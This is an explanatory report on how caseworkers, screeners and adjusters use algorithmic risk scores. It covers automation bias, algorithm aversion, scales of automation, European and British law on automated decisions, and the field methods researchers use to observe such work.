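# How frontline workers use algorithmic tools: evidence from field and process studies

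## Frontline decisions and the tools that inform them

A frontline worker is an employee who handles individual cases and makes or prepares the decision on each. In child protection, employment services, probation and insurance, many of these workers can now consult an algorithmic tool, which may be a scored form, a statistical model or a rule-based program that turns case data into a score, a category or an amount of money. Agencies and vendors usually describe the tools as aids that leave the decision to the worker, and procedure manuals set out when to consult the tool and what to record. Field researchers observe the work to learn what the manuals can't show about how workers use the tools in practice.

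Frontline workers make very different kinds of decisions. A call screener in child protection takes reports of possible abuse or neglect and either screens them in for investigation or screens them out, which closes them without one. Such reports bring more than seven million American children into contact with child protective services each year, according to *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026). An employment counsellor sorts jobseekers into those who can search alone and those who need training or close attention. A probation officer supervises an offender in the community and decides how often the person must report and whether to refer a missed appointment back to the court. An insurance adjuster puts a price on an injury, including the pain, which can't be priced from a bill.

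### Three kinds of tool

The simplest tool is a checklist with points. A probation form might ask for the person's age at first arrest, earlier convictions, employment and drug use. The points for each answer are added up, and the total puts the person in a low, medium or high risk band, which determines how often they have meetings. Anyone could do the arithmetic by hand, but answering the questions takes judgment, such as deciding whether a man who sleeps on his brother's sofa is "stably housed". A worker who knows the points can predict the total while she fills in the form.

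A statistical score computed from administrative records requires no answers from the worker. Eiermann and colleagues describe one from Douglas County, Colorado. Its developers fitted a regression model to past child welfare and public benefit records from the surrounding region. For each new report, the model uses 460 predictors to produce a number from 1 to 20, which ranks the child by the estimated chance of removal from the home within 24 months. Such a number is called a risk score, and the outcome it estimates, here removal within 24 months, is its prediction target. The calculation uses nothing from the new report itself. The screener's judgment and the score are therefore based on partly different evidence about the same child, so a disagreement between them doesn't necessarily mean that either is wrong.

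The third kind is the rule-based valuation program. A well-known example is Colossus, which values injury claims. In a simple version, the adjuster enters the diagnosis, the treatment and any lasting impairment, and the program applies its stored rules to produce a settlement figure or range. For a neck sprain with six weeks of physiotherapy, the range might be $4,000 to $5,500. As with the checklist, the worker supplies the inputs, so an adjuster who leaves out a symptom the doctor noted may lower the figure without disputing it.

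### Discretion under scarce time and information

The standard account of frontline work, Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), is older than most of these tools. It calls public service workers who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion in their jobs "street-level bureaucrats", such as teachers, police officers, social workers and judges. Lipsky argued that their decisions, their routines and the devices they invent to cope with uncertainty effectively become the agency's policy, regardless of what the legislature wrote.

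Lipsky tied this to working conditions. Resources are chronically short, and demand grows to meet supply. Goals are vague or in conflict, performance is hard to measure, and most clients have not come by choice. Lipsky said that his analysis depends on these conditions. Legal aid lawyers with only four or five cases at a time would behave differently. Insurance adjusters fit the account only in part because they work for private firms, but they also have considerable discretion in deciding individual cases.

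Time and information matter most for the use of tools. Officials in every bureaucracy decide with less information than they would like, but Lipsky observed that frontline workers often lack the time even to consider whether looking for more would be worth the effort. They would therefore probably welcome a score, which takes seconds to read. But the same book also gives a reason to expect resistance, because workers guard their discretion and managers often introduce standard rules to reduce it.

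Two of his cases show ways of guarding it. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority adopted a rule that applicants would get offers only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. The rule was meant to integrate the projects and take staff preferences out of assignments. Staff who wanted to favour particular applicants told them how to qualify as emergencies. They processed other applicants' files routinely, or lost them, and project managers failed to report vacancies. The office was so overloaded that nobody could check.

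The other case concerns doctors in the hospitals of the Veterans Administration, the US federal agency that cares for former soldiers. The rules barred them from treating outpatients, except for tests and care before an expected admission. Few patients on the pre-admission lists were admitted. When the agency opened an outpatient programme, one hospital's pre-admission list fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, and 51 patients transferred directly to the new programme. Lipsky inferred that doctors had been using the exception to treat people they never expected to admit. Such a practice is a workaround, an unofficial way of getting work done that departs from the prescribed procedure. The inference is persuasive, but it rests on patient lists, and Lipsky could draw it only because the rules changed.

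### Prescribed work and actual work

Lucy Suchman, a researcher at Xerox in Palo Alto, studied the same gap more directly in *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (1983), which examines an accounting office that paid suppliers' bills. As written, the procedure is a tidy sequence. The office files a purchase order, the receiving department marks off the goods as they arrive, an invoice comes in the post, a clerk compares the three papers, and the office pays if they agree.

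Suchman taped and transcribed a clerk and her supervisor dealing with an overdue invoice for two items. The purchase order was missing. The receiving department had marked eight items as delivered, the files showed payment for only two, and the supplier said the overdue invoice was the last one. That left four items that nobody seemed to have billed. After a long search, the clerk noticed that an invoice the office had already paid was marked "page 2" and that the tax on it didn't match the goods it listed. The lost first page must have covered the other four items. The supervisor told her to call the supplier and ask for it.

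None of this detective work appears in the procedure, and little of it would appear in the file. Once the history of a bill is clear, Suchman explained, the office pays as though the record were complete and fills in the missing papers where necessary. She saw completing records after the fact as a central part of record-keeping, not as faking, and thought the written procedure described the intended result more than how to reach it. She offered the case as suggestive, and it is one episode from one office in 1979. But it matters for anyone who studies algorithmic tools through case files, because a complete risk assessment in the file does not establish that the worker looked at it before deciding. Retrospective completion, which means filling in an assessment form after the decision it is meant to inform, can produce the same file.

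Later writers have given the gap several names. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams use the ergonomics terms "work-as-imagined" and "work-as-done", and stress that one can compare the two without insisting that either is right. Plainer terms are prescribed work and actual work. *Work analysis in post-taylorism organizations*, a paper from French ergonomics, uses *expected* work to mean the informal and implicit demands that other people place on a worker. These demands fall somewhere between prescribed and actual work. For example, a supervisor who shows disapproval whenever someone goes against a high score is making such a demand, though no manual contains it.

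Written procedures may still matter. Schmidt quotes Suchman and her colleague Wynn as saying that they did not mean to criticise procedural descriptions, only to point to the work of applying them, and he treats the role of formal procedures as an unsettled question. Some procedures probably do govern what happens. For example, if a computer system doesn't let a worker close a case until she has opened the score, she will open it, though she may ignore it.

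### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, divides the resulting mistakes into omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automated aid failed to flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow the aid's advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence in front of them.

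One of her experiments put 80 undergraduates through simulated flights with 100 events that called for a response. Some had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended actions; the others had only their instruments. The monitor failed to announce six events, and students with the monitor missed 2.44 of these on average, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the monitor recommended the wrong action, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although they had been told that the monitor could err and the instruments could not. Yet the group with the monitor did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84. Overestimating the monitor's reliability did not explain the errors, because on average the students underestimated it. The error rates from a joystick task surely don't apply to a caseworker reading a report, but the finding that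 an aid can raise average performance while producing its own kind of error may well apply.

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use algorithmic predictions. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists several causes, including a low tolerance for an algorithm's mistakes and a belief that algorithms fail to consider individual circumstances. According to the literature reviewed in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), people may reject an algorithm even when they know it is more accurate and rejecting it costs them money, and this tendency is often stronger among experts. Experienced caseworkers are experts who deal with individual circumstances, so one might expect them to show considerable aversion. But *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which treats over-compliance and under-compliance as opposite biases, cites evidence that time pressure and complex tasks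 may increase over-reliance, while accountability to others reduces it.

Both terms assume that someone knows how much the person should have relied on the tool. Experimenters can know this in a laboratory. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counted aversion only when participants rejected correct advice in rounds where they could confirm the answer by eye, and found rates of 45.1 percent in the general public and 44.4 percent at the United States Military Academy. In a child protection office, nobody knows the right answer on the day of the decision. A researcher who sees a worker set a score aside cannot tell from that alone whether the worker is averse to algorithms or has noticed something about the case. Departing from the tool is not in itself a sign of good judgment either. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites experiments in which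 people were typically wrong about when to diverge from algorithmic advice.

### One decision, seven ways of reaching it

Suppose a teacher reports to a child welfare agency that an eight-year-old boy has come to school hungry for two weeks and has a bruise he won't explain. The agency's tool gives the report a risk score of 17 out of 20. Guidance suggests investigating scores above 15 but leaves the choice to the screener, Dana. She screens the report in for investigation. The file contains the report, the score and her decision.

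Perhaps Dana read the report, decided to investigate, and then found that the score matched her decision. This independent agreement is roughly what a manual describes. Or she might have attributed the bruise to football and the hunger to a chaotic house move, and screened the report in only because the score was 17. That would be deference, which means following the tool's output because it is the tool's output, whatever one's own judgment. Deference need not be foolish. Eiermann and colleagues note that officials are more willing to embrace scores that they think are more accurate than human assessment, or that give them useful information they couldn't otherwise get.

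Suppose the records search had mixed up two families with the same surname, and the address on the screen was plainly wrong. If Dana relied on the score of 17 without checking the address, she made a commission error, probably because of automation bias. Deference to a score is a bias only when the worker relies on it more than is warranted.

With selective use, the worker relies on the output in some cases and ignores it in others. Dana may trust scores for families with long records and disregard them for newcomers. This family has a long record, so she would have used the 17 to decide a report she was unsure about. With symbolic compliance, the worker completes the required steps without letting the tool affect the decision. Dana would have opened the score because the system required it, ticked a box, and sent the report on because of the bruise.

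A workaround is a departure from the procedure, and workers may use one whatever they think of the score. If the rules require Dana to confirm every member of the household before running the tool, and this takes two days, she might enter the two names she has and get her score of 17 the same afternoon.

Finally, Dana may be averse to the tool. Last spring it gave a score of 2 to a child who ended up in hospital, and she hasn't trusted it since. She ignored the 17 and asked a colleague, who told her to investigate. An experiment that counts only rejected advice would not detect her aversion, because her decision matched the score by chance. Aversion also differs from symbolic compliance, since a worker with nothing against algorithms may comply only in form because she is busy.

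One way to separate these versions is to imagine the same report with a score of 3.

| How Dana used the score | Her decision had it been 3 | What an observer might notice at 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agreement | Screen in | She states her decision before opening the score |
| Deference | Screen out | She voices doubts about the report, then drops them |
| Automation bias | Probably screen out, again without checking | The wrong address passes without remark |
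| Selective use | Probably screen out, given the thick file | She asks how much history the family has |
| Symbolic compliance | Screen in | She opens the score last and doesn't discuss it |
| Workaround | Depends on how she treats the score | She runs the tool with names missing |
| Algorithm aversion | Screen in | She brings up last spring's case |

Screening in despite a score of 3 would count as an override, a decision recorded in the agency's data as departing from the tool's output. With a score of 17, no version produces an override. Eiermann and colleagues point out that researchers can often obtain data on outcomes, but that how workers interact with the scores before those outcomes is rarely observed or recorded. To notice the automation bias version, even an observer at the next desk would have to know the right address himself, because Dana has nothing to say about an address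 she never checked.

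## How official documents describe the human's part

An agency that adopts a scoring tool also produces a manual for staff, a page of answers for the public and, if someone sues, a court filing. Most of these documents describe the human's part in a sentence or two. Those descriptions are good evidence of who has the authority to decide and what steps managers prescribe, but weaker evidence of what workers do in practice, because they can be written without observing the work.

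Ben Green of the University of Michigan collected 41 official documents for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. They are 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on risk scores used in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, seven call for "meaningful" human input, and fourteen, including all ten on the American risk scores, stress that a person keeps discretion. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, wrote of its child welfare score that "supervisors have full discretion over call screening decisions".

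The county wrote this in response to public concern. It records that supervisors have a permission, but not whether they ever use it. Agencies may also describe the same tool in two ways. According to Green, Austria's employment service praised its jobseeker algorithm for objectivity and precision, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics raised its limits. Someone who read only one of these descriptions would misjudge how much weight counsellors were meant to give the algorithm.

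### Scales and loops

Engineers describe the human's part more exactly, using formal scales of "levels of automation" that specify how a task is divided between person and machine. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised the best-known scale in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The right-hand column below applies it to a child protection office that can respond to a report in four ways, from closing it to visiting the same day.

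| Level | The computer's part | In a screening office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The screener has only the report |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The program lists the four responses |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It lists two |
| 4 | Suggests one | It suggests a visit |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | It orders the visit when she clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It orders the visit after an hour unless she cancels |
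| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It orders the visit and notifies her |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | She can look the visit up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | The program determines whether she gets a notice |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | No screener has any part |

In the earlier example, the tool gave Dana, the screener, a score of 17 out of 20. The tool belongs at level 4 only because the agency's guidance suggests investigating scores above 15. Without that guidance, the tool would provide only a number, which has no obvious place on a scale that counts options. The tool's level therefore depends on the agency's guidance as well as on the software.

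Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single scale with four functions, each of which designers can automate to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Dana's tool scores high on the first two, since it fetches the family's records and computes the score without her. It scores low on choice, where it offers a suggestion, and zero on action, because she sends the report on herself. This describes the tool better than "level 4" because it shows that the tool has done most of the task before Dana chooses. The model was meant to help designers decide what to automate and how far. They are supposed to judge each arrangement by its effects on people, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, which a level alone doesn't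 record.

The third vocabulary, common in debates about autonomous weapons, is coarser. A person is *in the loop*, as Dana is, if nothing happens until she acts. A person is *on the loop* if the system acts unless she steps in, as at level 6. Everyone is *out of the loop* if the system acts and nobody can stop it.

Such labels also hide differences between tools. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that a "suggesting" system could produce a single risk score or paragraphs of text. They add that identical algorithms can have different results in different organisations, which is the larger problem for anyone trying to infer practice from a label.

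### Two offices with one label

Two hypothetical child protection offices, Alder and Birch, use the same software and guidance. Both manuals contain the sentence "The score supports the screener, who makes the decision." Both offices are labelled level 4 with a person in the loop. They differ in five ways that neither the label nor the sentence covers.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| When the screener sees the score | After typing a provisional decision | Before reading the report |
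| Who enters the household members | The screener, who can correct them | A clerk, whose entries she can't change |
| What an override costs | Half a minute, to pick a reason from a list | About 40 minutes, for a written case and a supervisor's signature |
| Who counts overrides | A reviewer who reads a sample of all decisions, without names | A manager who posts each screener's monthly total |
| What screeners think a high score means | Removal within 24 months is likelier than for most reported children | Someone is probably abusing this child now |

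In one week each office receives the same 100 reports, and 30 of them score above 15. Based on the reports alone, screeners in either office would investigate 18 of the 30 and close the other 12. At Alder they type those decisions, then look at the scores, reread the 12 and change their minds about four. That leaves eight overrides, which take four minutes of work in total.

At Birch the screeners read each report already believing that the child is probably being abused. For seven of the 12, no doubt ever forms. Five doubts remain, and acting on all of them would take three hours and twenty minutes and raise five people's totals on the manager's list. The screeners override one score. (The paperwork is not far-fetched: Allegheny County, too, requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval.)

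Alder has now investigated 22 of the 30, and Birch has investigated 29. For high scores, Birch is close to de facto automation, where the tool's output settles the outcome even though a person formally decides. Birch's manual is still accurate, because a screener made every decision.

Data entry rules affect how many overrides an office records. Suppose a household list includes a half-brother who moved out two years ago, and his record raises the score from 12 to 17. A screener at Alder deletes his name and runs the tool again, while a screener at Birch can only override the score. The same disagreement therefore appears in Birch's statistics but not in Alder's.

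Alder isn't necessarily the safer office, since some of the eight reports it closed may have needed a visit. It could also be sensible to make overrides difficult for screeners if they are bad at spotting the tool's errors.

### Legal tests that look past the label

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Read literally, "solely" would let an agency avoid the article by having someone click "approve".

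The EU Court of Justice narrowed one such loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit-scoring company involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

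The Court set out three conditions for Article 22: there must be a decision, based solely on automated processing, that significantly affects the person. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the score itself. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always leads a bank to refuse a loan. The Court held that when a third party "draws strongly" on a score like this, producing the score is itself an automated decision, which Article 22 prohibits unless an exception applies. Otherwise nobody would owe the borrower an explanation, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank generally wouldn't know how the score was calculated.

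So the legal status of a score can depend on what its recipients do with it. But the Court gave no figure for "strongly", and it took the finding about banks from the German court. Such a finding may be hard to prove. Birch followed 29 of 30 high scores, which looks like "almost all cases". Its screeners would have investigated 18 of those reports anyway, so the score changed 11 decisions at Birch, and it changed four at Alder. A judge with only the files would see that Birch followed 29 high scores and Alder 22, but not how many decisions the scores changed. The judgment also concerned a scoring company and a separate bank. If an agency calculates its own score, the dispute is more likely to be about whether the worker's decision was "solely" automated, which the Court didn't have to settle.

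Article 22 still applied in its existing form in late October 2026, but its text may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the European Commission's proposed amendments would mean the article was no longer a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise draft among the member states appeared to drop that change (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The member states announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but talks with the European Parliament can't start until Parliament has its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

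Britain changed its rules on automated decisions on 5 February 2026. A decision there now counts as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". That classification also matters less than it did. Erskine-Fox, a lawyer, describes the change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system built on safeguards. For most automated decisions, an organisation must now tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

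The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, set out a test for meaningful human involvement in its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* The person should review the decision while it can still be changed, have the authority and discretion to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. The test applies to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Someone who only enters data does not meet it either. On this reading, an adjuster who types in a diagnosis and pays whatever figure the program returns would not be meaningfully involved, even though she handled the claim from start to finish.

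Birch would be a hard case because its screeners act in time and have formal authority, but they misunderstand the score and can't realistically disagree with it often. The regulator's draft impact assessment (ICO, May 2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, is mainly a rule about design. Providers of high-risk systems must build them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. Software like Birch's could pass, since it has an override button. Article 26 covers the conditions in the office. It requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support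 them.

No office has to meet these high-risk duties yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments the EU adopted on 29 June postponed them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those that assess eligibility for public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

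### Can people do what the policies ask?

These rules assume that a person with enough authority and training would catch a tool's mistakes. Green argues that research gives little support for this. Police officers in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from pretrial risk scores, typically to detain people whose scores indicated release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations don't reliably help either, since in some experiments they increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. Automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output, which casts doubt on the part of Article 14 that relies on awareness.

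He also gives a reason to expect failure. Agencies adopt a tool because they think it predicts better than their staff, then assign the same staff to find its errors. Judging someone else's prediction without knowing how it was made can be harder than making one's own.

He also argues that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it is harmful, because it reassures legislators about tools they should have rejected and shifts blame to the workers who use them. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man on a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

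Green's clearest example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score for the likelihood of arrest within two years, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because, it said, the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so one that is never allowed to change a sentence is useless.

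Before an agency uses a tool in high-stakes decisions, Green would require it to justify the choice in writing and show by experiment that people can oversee the tool and make better decisions with it. The experiments would ideally test laypeople first and then practitioners. The public or an elected body would then have to approve.

The best reply accepts much of the evidence but interprets it differently. *How Context Matters*, a study of jobseeker profiling in Polish employment offices, notes that earlier research focused on the cognitive limits that lead people to over-rely on automated systems. It identifies four other kinds of influence on caseworkers' oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Birch's screeners had the same abilities as Alder's, so if the study is right, a low override rate may reflect caseloads and sign-off rules more than any fixed human weakness.

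This weakens the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, and Green himself calls how much oversight could improve an open empirical question. It is a much weaker defence of the policies he criticises, since a right to override would change nothing at Birch. Policies would have to regulate working conditions, such as the order of steps and the burden of disagreeing. Alder's rule that screeners commit to a judgment before they see the score is one candidate. Green cites experiments in which a similar step helped, but an agency would have to test in its own office whether it still helps screeners with a full queue of reports.

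## How researchers gain access and what each method can observe

Researchers have to get into an office to find out whether real screeners work like those at Alder or those at Birch, and public agencies rarely let them in. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) note this in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, where they thank Allegheny County for being an exception. How researchers gain access also affects their findings, because whoever grants access can usually decide which rooms, staff and records it covers.

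### Routes into an agency

The most direct way to gain access is to get management's permission. Allegheny County let outside researchers watch and interview call screeners and supervisors during two visits over two weeks. Workers took part voluntarily, and one of the 13 declined audio recording. The researchers analyzed the data and wrote up the study independently of the department. To stop colleagues from identifying participants, they published workers' backgrounds only as totals and removed participant labels from a few sensitive quotations. This was sensible in such a small study, but readers can't tell whether those remarks came from one worker or several.

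Access can also fail without anyone refusing it. In *Professional judgment, practitioner expertise and organisational culture in child protection*, Whittaker (2014) studied how English social workers in teams without a scoring tool make decisions. He completed the ethics application for one local authority, but the person who could have arranged access changed jobs and wasn't replaced. At a second authority, a senior manager promised to pass his application to the "research committee". Three months later, Whittaker learned that the manager had retired and that the committee didn't exist. The service manager gave him access after a long telephone interview.

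Whittaker's other site belonged to the National Health Service, which has a formal ethics procedure, and members of its ethics committee had significant concerns about using client files as data. He left the files out partly because of these concerns, and partly because he needed a staff login to read some of them and doubted that they contained the full story of a decision. He never asked to watch social workers with families because he assumed that he wouldn't get approval, so an access agreement wouldn't show this restriction. He later questioned his assumption because other researchers had managed to observe these meetings.

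Researchers sometimes cannot observe a decision because it is made in a different organisation from the one they are studying. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), Saxena and Guha spent two years studying a private non-profit agency in Wisconsin that provides child welfare services under contract to the state. State staff answer the hotline and use a risk assessment algorithm to decide which calls to investigate. Saxena and Guha had no access to that step, so they could not observe how staff screened calls.

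Douglas County gave Eiermann and colleagues access as part of a randomised trial. The county assigned some screening teams to see the new risk score and others to work without it, and agreed to film their meetings. Joining an evaluation gives researchers a comparison group and a partner with a reason to cooperate, but it limits them to the tool and the period that the agency wants evaluated. The data-use agreement forbids the researchers to share the transcripts and requires them to destroy the data when the agreement ends, which protects the families discussed in the meetings. Eiermann and colleagues published their analysis code and a description of how they classified remarks, so others can check the procedure, but they cannot reread a conversation and dispute what a caseworker meant.

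Courts are easier to enter because they have little control over who attends public hearings. *Risk Roulette* (Robson, 2024) draws on pretrial hearings in New Jersey, interviews with prosecutors and defence lawyers, and archival data. But an observer in the gallery would not know that a judge had read the risk score before the hearing if the judge did not mention it.

Researchers can bypass the employer by finding workers through a union, a professional body or acquaintances and interviewing them away from work. The employer then has no say in who talks, although its confidentiality rules still limit what workers can reveal about cases. The researchers also can't check workers' accounts against what happens on the job.

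Freedom-of-information requests give access to documents instead of people. The news organisation ProPublica began its "Machine Bias" series in May 2016 (Diakopoulos, *The Algorithms Beat*). For the series, it used these requests to obtain more than 10,000 files on criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and analysed them alongside the defendants' COMPAS risk scores, according to *The ethnographer and the algorithm* (Christin, 2020). It then published the data, and academics used them to test other measures of fairness. The Douglas agreement rules out that kind of reuse. Requests can produce only what an agency chose to record, and the agency can withhold whatever the law exempts.

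Litigation can force an agency to disclose more than it would voluntarily. In an American civil suit, each side can demand internal manuals and emails and question employees under oath. The agency's lawyers can contest each demand, however, and a settlement may keep the documents out of public view. The documents also concern a disputed case, which may be far from typical.

### One half-hour, five methods

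Suppose Dana, the screener in the earlier example, takes a call at 9:00 and reads the family's records. At 9:20 she opens the risk score, which is 17. She frowns and mutters to a colleague, "That'll be the uncle." She removes the uncle from the household list, runs the tool again, gets 12, and screens the report out at 9:30. The table compares what five researchers would learn.

| Method | What the researcher gets | What the researcher misses |
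|---|---|---|
| Shadowing, which means following a worker without interrupting | The order of events, the frown, the remark and the second run | Why Dana removed the uncle |
| Contextual inquiry with thinking aloud, in which the researcher also asks questions and the worker voices her thoughts | Her explanation, which is that the uncle has moved out | Whether she would have reasoned this way with nobody asking |
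| Audio recording | Her exact words, which others can check | The screen, the frown and any silent thought |
| Retrospective interview | What she remembers a month later and thinks worth telling | Steps she has forgotten or never noticed |
| Log analysis, using the records the software keeps | Both scores with their times, and the same for thousands of other reports | Whether she corrected an error or wanted a lower number |

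In Allegheny, Kawakami and colleagues used contextual inquiry. They acted as apprentices, asking questions while screeners worked and having them think aloud when making a recommendation. To avoid disrupting the work, they asked nothing during calls. This was probably the only decent approach, but screeners form part of their view of a family on the telephone, so they had done some of their reasoning before they began to think aloud. Observation is also slow, since only seven of the 32 calls the researchers watched led to a recommendation that used the tool.

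Logs cover far more decisions than observation does, but record less about each. De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed Allegheny's decision records and found that workers often overrode erroneous scores. They could only guess that workers were checking the scores against information the model lacked. Kawakami and colleagues later watched workers make such checks, which likely explain the overrides.

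Whittaker argues against relying on interviews alone because people may be unaware of how they make sense of a case, or may give an "official" version that explains how they would defend a judgment rather than how they reached it. He therefore questioned managers as they read referrals, and held most formal interviews after observing the teams.

The workers Saxena and Guha studied knew their tools as "assessments" and did not recognise the automated parts as algorithms, so an interviewer who asked for opinions on algorithms might have learned little. But the first author had already sat through 80 team meetings and could ask about particular frustrations that had come up there. Most case managers at the agency leave within two years, so the researchers concentrated on experienced staff, and only two of their 20 interviewees were case managers. The interviews would therefore have missed workers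 who had found the tools unbearable and quit.

Recordings don't rely on participants' memories. Eiermann and colleagues point out that their transcripts contain actual deliberations instead of hypothetical cases or later reflections. However, 11 of the 52 filmed meetings were not properly saved. The researchers could tell speakers apart within a meeting by details such as clothing, but they couldn't follow a person from one meeting to the next, so they couldn't tell whether one persistent sceptic made much of the criticism of the score. The method also depends on people talking, so it suits a team that decides by discussion better than an insurance adjuster working alone.

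### Christin's proposals for opaque algorithms

Even a researcher who observes an office for a year may never learn how the tool computes its output. Christin lists four obstacles. Organisations keep code secret, most people can't read it, machine learning systems develop in ways that even experts can't follow, and some systems are too large for anyone to trace a decision through them. An audit avoids these obstacles by examining the outputs, as ProPublica did with COMPAS scores. It can reveal discrimination, but not how people use the scores.

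Christin recommends ethnography, the first-hand study of people's practices, usually through observation and interviews. Since ethnographers can study only what they have access to, she suggests that they stop trying to look inside the algorithm and examine how people, software and institutions come to work together. She calls this "enrollment", a term from Michel Callon's study of scallop fishing in a French bay in the 1970s. Marine biologists persuaded fishermen to leave the scallops alone while the biologists tested a Japanese method of growing larvae on collectors. After a successful first year, the larvae stopped growing there, the fishermen went back to fishing, and the arrangement collapsed. In Callon's account, it had depended on the larvae as much as on the people. Likewise, a risk score depends on accurate household lists and willing screeners as well as a good model.

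One of Christin's three strategies, *algorithmic refraction*, is to study what changes when a tool enters an existing organisation. Stanford News (2017) reports that she observed three newsrooms in Paris and two in New York between 2011 and 2015, and had been gathering information on four criminal courts since then. Some journalists dismissed audience-counting software as a source of "vanity metrics", while others welcomed it as democratic feedback. Researchers can use such differences to learn about each newsroom's priorities without knowing the software's code.

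*Algorithmic comparison* compares different kinds of organisation. Christin and Sarah Brayne studied police departments and criminal courts and found that the police implemented predictive tools more strictly, which they connect to the police's stricter hierarchy. They may be right, but the tools also differed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of hierarchy from the effect of software. Comparing two offices that use the same tool would better isolate the effect of the organisation.

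*Algorithmic triangulation* uses algorithms to collect material. For example, a researcher enters key terms and names into an online system and checks the results for people and cases she has missed. This works for social media, but an outsider can't experiment with families' records in a child protection system. The nearest equivalent is to study the experiments workers run themselves. Screeners in Allegheny described leaving a relative out of the calculation, noting the score, and running it again with the relative included.

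Publishing the code would probably not make these methods unnecessary. *Beyond opening up the black box* (2017) describes how newcomers to Wikipedia, despite its strong open-source ethos, still have to learn an organisational culture that the site's algorithmic systems support. Similarly, a researcher could not learn from a published model which scores screeners talk about, or whom they ask when a score looks wrong.

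### Observer effects

People who know they are being watched may follow the manual more closely than usual. The Douglas County caseworkers knew they were being watched. When one asked whether the meeting was part of the research, a colleague replied that this was "why they're watching us". Eiermann and colleagues accept that this could have biased their findings, but they think any effect was small because the caseworkers didn't know what questions the researchers would use the recordings to answer, and because they chatted freely about their personal interests.

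The small talk is weaker evidence than it looks, because mentioning a hobby on camera carries no risk, whereas openly ignoring a tool that one's employer is testing might. The direction of any bias is also unclear. Caseworkers might have consulted the score more dutifully because they were being filmed, or they might have made a point of showing independent judgment. The recordings are probably better evidence of the kinds of argument caseworkers used than of how often the score would have influenced them in private.

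Whittaker draws three other replies from the research literature. Workers get used to an observer, urgent tasks take up their attention, and recording devices are now a normal part of life. The first reply depends on how much time the observer spends with the same workers. Whittaker spent 18 full working days with his local authority teams and 22 days at the health service site. In Allegheny, different workers were present at each visit, so they had much less time to get used to an observer. The reply about urgent tasks fits a hotline fairly well, since a screener talking to a distressed caller has little attention left for impressing an observer.

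The researcher also treats staff's reactions to his presence as data. If they stop talking about overrides when he walks in, he has at least learned that the subject is sensitive.

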